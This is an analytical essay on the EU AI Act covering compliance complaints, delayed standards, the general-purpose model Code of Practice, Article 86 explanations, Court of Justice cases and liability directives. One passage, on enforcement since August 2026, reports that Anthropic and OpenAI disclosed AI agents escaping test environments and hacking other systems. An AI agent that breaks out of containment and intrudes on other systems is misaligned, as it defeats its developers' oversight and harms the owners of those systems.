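Many companies have the opposite complaint. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) examines how organisations were preparing for the Act. It is based on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from businesses of different sizes and from civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it.

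Most participants supported the Act's aims and the idea of sorting AI by risk, but the companies complained that they could not tell which tier their products belonged in, or who would be responsible after one company modified another's model. They also described duplicated work. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with German risk management rules for banks. Some companies avoided high-risk products, and some put off compliance until there was an authority to enforce it.

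One interviewee, Maria Zerhusen, was head of research at Empion, a German human resources company in the same field as the maker of the CV program. She said that Empion had started risk analyses and testing early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". But she also thought the Act might be among the most significant obstacles to innovation in European regulation, and that companies that took it seriously were at a disadvantage while others ignored it.

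Civil society participants mostly defended the Act and wanted it tightened. One described the boundary of the high-risk category in the justice system as a loophole for opting out. Jürgen Bering, of the German civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, found it somewhat hypocritical of businesses to help cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the law.

Because the sample is small and was chosen for variety, the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common or expensive they are. The companies would also benefit from lighter rules, and they were describing high-risk duties that did not yet apply. The point about duplication is the most convincing, because anyone can compare the two sets of banking rules. It is weaker support for the company with the CV program, because recruitment has no equivalent of banking supervision.

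The duties can be both too vague and too heavy. A careful company that doesn't know what "sufficiently representative" means will pay lawyers and run extra tests to be safe, while a careless one can interpret the phrase in its own favor. Clear standards would reduce costs for careful companies and make careless ones easier to catch, which is why both businesses and civil society groups in the study by Hacker and colleagues asked for them.

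### Where the standards stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already involved in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This probably saves time, but it also means that fewer people write rules whose legitimacy critics already question.

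The first standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal in October, and following it has created a presumption of conformity since the 14th of that month, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

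This standard mainly helps with Article 17, as the Estonian standards organisation EVS notes. The company with the CV program can now use it to organise its compliance work, but still has no listed standard for data, accuracy or acceptable risk. If the other standards arrive on schedule and the Commission approves them quickly, the company will have most of 2027 to apply them before the high-risk rules begin in December.

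### Will the Act be hollowed out?

Kaminski and Selbst warn that weak standards, poor enforcement or later amendments could make the Act ineffective. It is too early to tell whether this will happen to the high-risk rules. The rules on general-purpose models are further along, and a Code of Practice serves much of the purpose that standards are supposed to serve elsewhere in the Act.

The AI Office brought together independent experts to write the Code, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part. According to an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati that Kaminski and Selbst cite, model companies lobbied hard and had privileged access to the latest drafts. Several American companies said they would not sign. The Commission approved the Code anyway in August 2025, and Kaminski and Selbst accept that it withstood the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

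Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the Code, at least until a harmonised standard exists. Kaminski and Selbst fear that companies will then pick whichever of the two is less demanding. As of October 2026, companies did not have that choice, because the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Code is also less useful to companies than a standard would be, because it does not create a presumption of conformity.

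Parts of the Code are fairly specific. Commitment 8 requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outside inspector could check all of this, but companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to check. Even the four responsibilities need clarifying, so *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, offers a legal interpretation and a checklist. Commitment 8 therefore has some substance, but it deals with how a company organises itself and sets no limit on acceptable risk.

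The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2026. In December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If the investigations go ahead, they will count against the prediction of weak enforcement, because these are two of the most powerful companies the Act covers.

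Such a case may run into a legal obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the companies could argue that some of their tests fall outside it. Even a successful case would reveal little about how the Act will work for recruitment software, because the Commission can concentrate on a few large model developers, while national authorities will have to supervise many smaller companies that have assessed themselves.

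## What a person harmed by an AI system can do

Suppose an employer buys a CV-scoring program, the program gives an applicant a low score, and a recruiter rejects her. Most of the Act's requirements concern what the provider did before she applied, but the Act also entitles her to a notice, an explanation and a way to complain.

### The applicant's steps under the Act

A person harmed by an AI system first has to learn that one was involved. Under Article 26(11), an employer that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using one. Recital 93 adds that the employer should also tell them the system's purpose and that they have a right to an explanation. The employer doesn't have to reveal the score the system gave them.

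A person harmed by an employer's decision can ask for an explanation under Article 86 if she meets certain conditions. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the employer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The last condition is generous because it depends on her own view of the harm.

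The employer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and of the main elements of the decision. The employer might tell her that the program gave little credit for experience gained abroad and that the recruiter read only CVs scoring above 50. She could use this to judge whether to suspect discrimination. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, so the employer can explain the rejection fully and leave it in place.

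The employer may not know why the applicant scored 31. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers information that helps explain a system's output, but only "where applicable". If the provider supplied little, she will probably get a vague answer.

A job applicant rejected by an AI system can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think that someone broke the Act. As Kaminski and Selbst note, the authority handles her complaint through its standard process. It may fine the provider or order the provider to correct the program, but she gets neither the job nor any money. The Act gives her no right to sue the provider.

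Most of these steps are not yet usable. Legislators postponed Article 26, among other rules, to December 2027. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which began to apply in August 2026. But the Article 86 right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the high-risk rules for Annex III do not apply yet, so an applicant rejected today probably can't rely on it. The consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0*, from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), already contains a model letter for requesting an Article 86 explanation.

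### From no rights to a few

The 2021 draft offered the applicant even less. Kaminski wrote in her 2023 article that it gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems, which she found odd in a law aimed largely at protecting human rights. The EU's data protection regulators had made the same objection in June 2021. They called the missing reference to affected individuals a "blind spot" and asked for rights and remedies, including a right to an explanation. They also objected that the draft required only providers to reduce risks, although the organisation using a system is sometimes better placed to do so.

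Kaminski and Selbst trace both Article 86 and the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 to these objections. Consumer groups also pushed for the right to an explanation in Article 86. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, counts that right as a successful demand. It argues that without explanations people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, including decisions about jobs.

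Article 27 helps some applicants more than others. A city council that uses the hiring program must carry out the assessment, set out how people can complain, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. An ordinary private employer has none of these duties, even if it rejects far more people than the council does. Legislators may have wanted to spare companies the paperwork, but that reason has little to do with how much a rejection harms the applicant.

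Kaminski's 2023 sentence is therefore out of date. In the later article, she and Selbst acknowledge a few exceptions but say that the Act otherwise gives people no specific individual rights, an omission they call "bizarre" in a law meant partly to protect fundamental rights. Their more specific objection, which is harder to answer, is that the provider has detailed duties about data, testing and accuracy, but the applicant cannot go to court under the Act to enforce any of them.

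### What remedies do besides pay compensation

Kaminski pointed out in her account of policy baggage that risk regulation often leaves injured people without compensation. She also thinks individual remedies matter even when little money is at stake. A person who can contest a decision gets an answer about her own case, which respects her dignity in a way that a low average error rate does not. Remedies can also make a system of rules more legitimate. Kaminski cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research suggests that people's behaviour towards legal authorities depends heavily on whether they find the procedures fair.

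Her third argument is that lawsuits help regulators learn. Court cases bring up facts that regulators did not anticipate, and judges' answers can become part of later rules. Kaminski quotes the American legal scholar Douglas Kysar, who suggests that sophisticated regulation may owe its sophistication to earlier litigation. Without lawsuits, regulators can still update their rules by consulting companies regularly, but Kaminski warns that this gives the companies a chance to capture the process. Companies that neglect their duties also face one fewer sanction if they can't be sued.

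The argument that regulators can learn from court cases fits poorly with Kaminski's own case for risk regulation, which rests partly on how rarely people can sue over AI. If few cases reach court, regulators will learn little from judges, and judges will hear mostly from people who are unusually persistent or have good lawyers. Still, a few cases can be enough when a court's rulings bind everyone else, as the Court of Justice's rulings on EU law do.

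### How cases reach the Court of Justice

An individual with a complaint against a company has to bring a case in her own country. She cannot go straight to the Court of Justice, but the national court can refer a question of EU law to it. The GDPR and the AI Act differ greatly in how easy they make it to start that national case.

| What she wants to do | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to an authority | Yes, and the authority must tell her the outcome | Yes, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account |
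| Sue the authority | Yes | Depends on national law |
| Sue the company | Yes | The Act creates no such right |
| Claim compensation | Yes, including for distress | The Act creates no such right |

Kaminski and Selbst argue that the GDPR's routes to the Court have let it act as a backstop for fundamental rights, though slowly. They expect fewer fundamental rights cases to reach it under the AI Act. The Act uses judges mainly to approve exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification by police.

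Kaminski and Selbst's conclusion needs some qualification. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the employer, and the EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. If the employer refuses to explain, a national court should therefore be able to hear her claim, and it could ask the EU Court of Justice what Article 86 requires. Kaminski and Selbst also mention that some provisions may have "direct effect", meaning they are clear and unconditional enough for a person to invoke in a national court.

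A provider fined for breaching its duties can challenge the fine in court, and that court may ask the Court of Justice what "sufficiently representative" data means. An applicant harmed by the system has no equally reliable way to raise the question. The Court could therefore end up interpreting the high-risk requirements mostly in cases that companies bring, without hearing from the people those requirements protect.

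### A phone contract for €10 a month

*CK* (C-203/22) shows what a person can obtain through the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute reached Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to tell her.

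The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims business secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the case, the company may keep its algorithm secret but must explain it.

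For a job applicant, this means that "our software is confidential" is no longer a complete answer under the GDPR. However, the right that the ruling interprets covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it does not apply if a recruiter really weighs the score alongside the CV. That limit is not entirely firm, because in 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

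Article 86 covers any decision taken "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a human is fully involved. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Kaminski and Selbst report that *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2026) describes a "hydraulic effect" between Article 86 and other laws, including the GDPR. The term suggests that as judges widen the right under one law, the right under the other shrinks.

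According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 is likely to have a limited effect, both for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for credit scoring, where the GDPR already applies broadly. Article 86 could matter more in recruitment, since employers often combine a score with a person's judgement. The applicant loses little if the GDPR applies instead, because it gives her better access to court. But she may not know which law to cite until the employer tells her how it used the score.

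### The first questions about Article 86

The Court has already received questions about Article 86 from a billing dispute. Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer replied that its automatic billing was automated decision-making under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions in November 2024.

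The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) include whether a court can demand the source code behind a bill, whether a judge must be able to review the bill, and whether a company that uses an AI system has to involve lawyers with "high moral and ethical standards". Several others are about the fee for ending a phone contract early and don't involve AI.

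The case is a poor test of the right to an explanation because Article 86 did not yet apply when the Bulgarian court asked about it, and Annex III does not list phone billing. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, treated the case as undecided in May 2026 and wrote that neither it nor a second reference, C-245/25, could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The second reference raises the better question, reproduced by EU Law Radar, of whether a company satisfies the right if an expert has used professional skill and experience to check the AI's result. An employer could similarly argue that it satisfies the right if a recruiter looked over a score.

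The Sofia court sent another reference in July 2025, in a dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian judges had not given enough information about why they needed an answer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). C-806/24 could fail in a similar way. Even so, the Yettel dispute supports one of Kaminski and Selbst's caveats, that some questions about the Act will reach the Court regardless. The customer needed no right to sue under the Act, because the company had sued first.

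### Rights from other laws

The main reply to Kaminski and Selbst is that the Act was never meant to help people harmed by AI systems on its own. Eike Graef and Paul Nemitz, whom they quote, argued in a 2024 article for reading the proposed Act together with the EU's other laws and initiatives, because legislators designed them to "complement and strengthen each other". Kaminski and Selbst accept that existing rights partly justify the Act's product-safety approach.

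Graef and Nemitz's reply that the laws strengthen each other is quite strong in the case of the rejected applicant. Besides using her GDPR rights, she can sue the employer for discrimination. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that EU law did not entitle her to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence in her favour. A notice under Article 26 and an explanation under Article 86 would give someone in Meister's position much more information.

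Equality law protects people only on certain grounds, such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. If a hiring program marks an applicant down for an irregular work history, she has no discrimination claim unless she can connect that history to one of these grounds. Equality claims are also mainly against the employer. A fault in the program may affect applicants to hundreds of companies, and each applicant would have to bring a claim against the company that rejected her, while the provider that could fix the fault would not be in court.

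Group lawsuits could fill part of this gap. The AI Act amended the EU's directive on representative actions, so consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively. This amendment, which Kaminski and Selbst do not discuss, weakens their account of the Act as a law that only authorities can enforce. It should help people refused a loan by a bank's software, but it may not help job applicants, who are probably not "consumers" in the legal sense.

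### Two liability directives

Kaminski and Selbst also argue that product liability law normally supports product safety rules by letting injured people sue, and that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to support the Act. The second claim is wrong, because the EU has had a product liability directive since 1985, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. A footnote in their article cites a contrary view by Deimante Rimkute, who argues that existing product liability law still pushes member states towards common rules on AI.

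The revised directive, (EU) 2024/2853, defines software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If an AI-controlled lift door crushes someone's hand, a breach of the AI Act could therefore help the victim win.

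The directive does much less for the applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability, so she could not claim for the salary she missed. If the rejection caused diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to show that the program was unsafe and that its defect made her ill.

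Correcting the paper's statement strengthens its larger argument. The EU does have a liability law alongside the Act, but that law protects people far better against physical harm than against violations of their rights.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have narrowed the difference by making it easier to sue under national laws that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI recruitment as one example. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal, and some members of the European Parliament tried to save it.

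Graef and Nemitz published their article while that proposal was still pending, so fewer laws now surround the Act than were planned at the time. Under the proposal, the applicant would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, and equality law already eases her burden of proof against the employer. She mainly lost help in suing the provider, and that claim now depends on national law. In Germany, for instance, people can seek damages from a company that breaks a law meant to protect them, but the courts would first have to decide that the AI Act's requirements for providers count as such a law.
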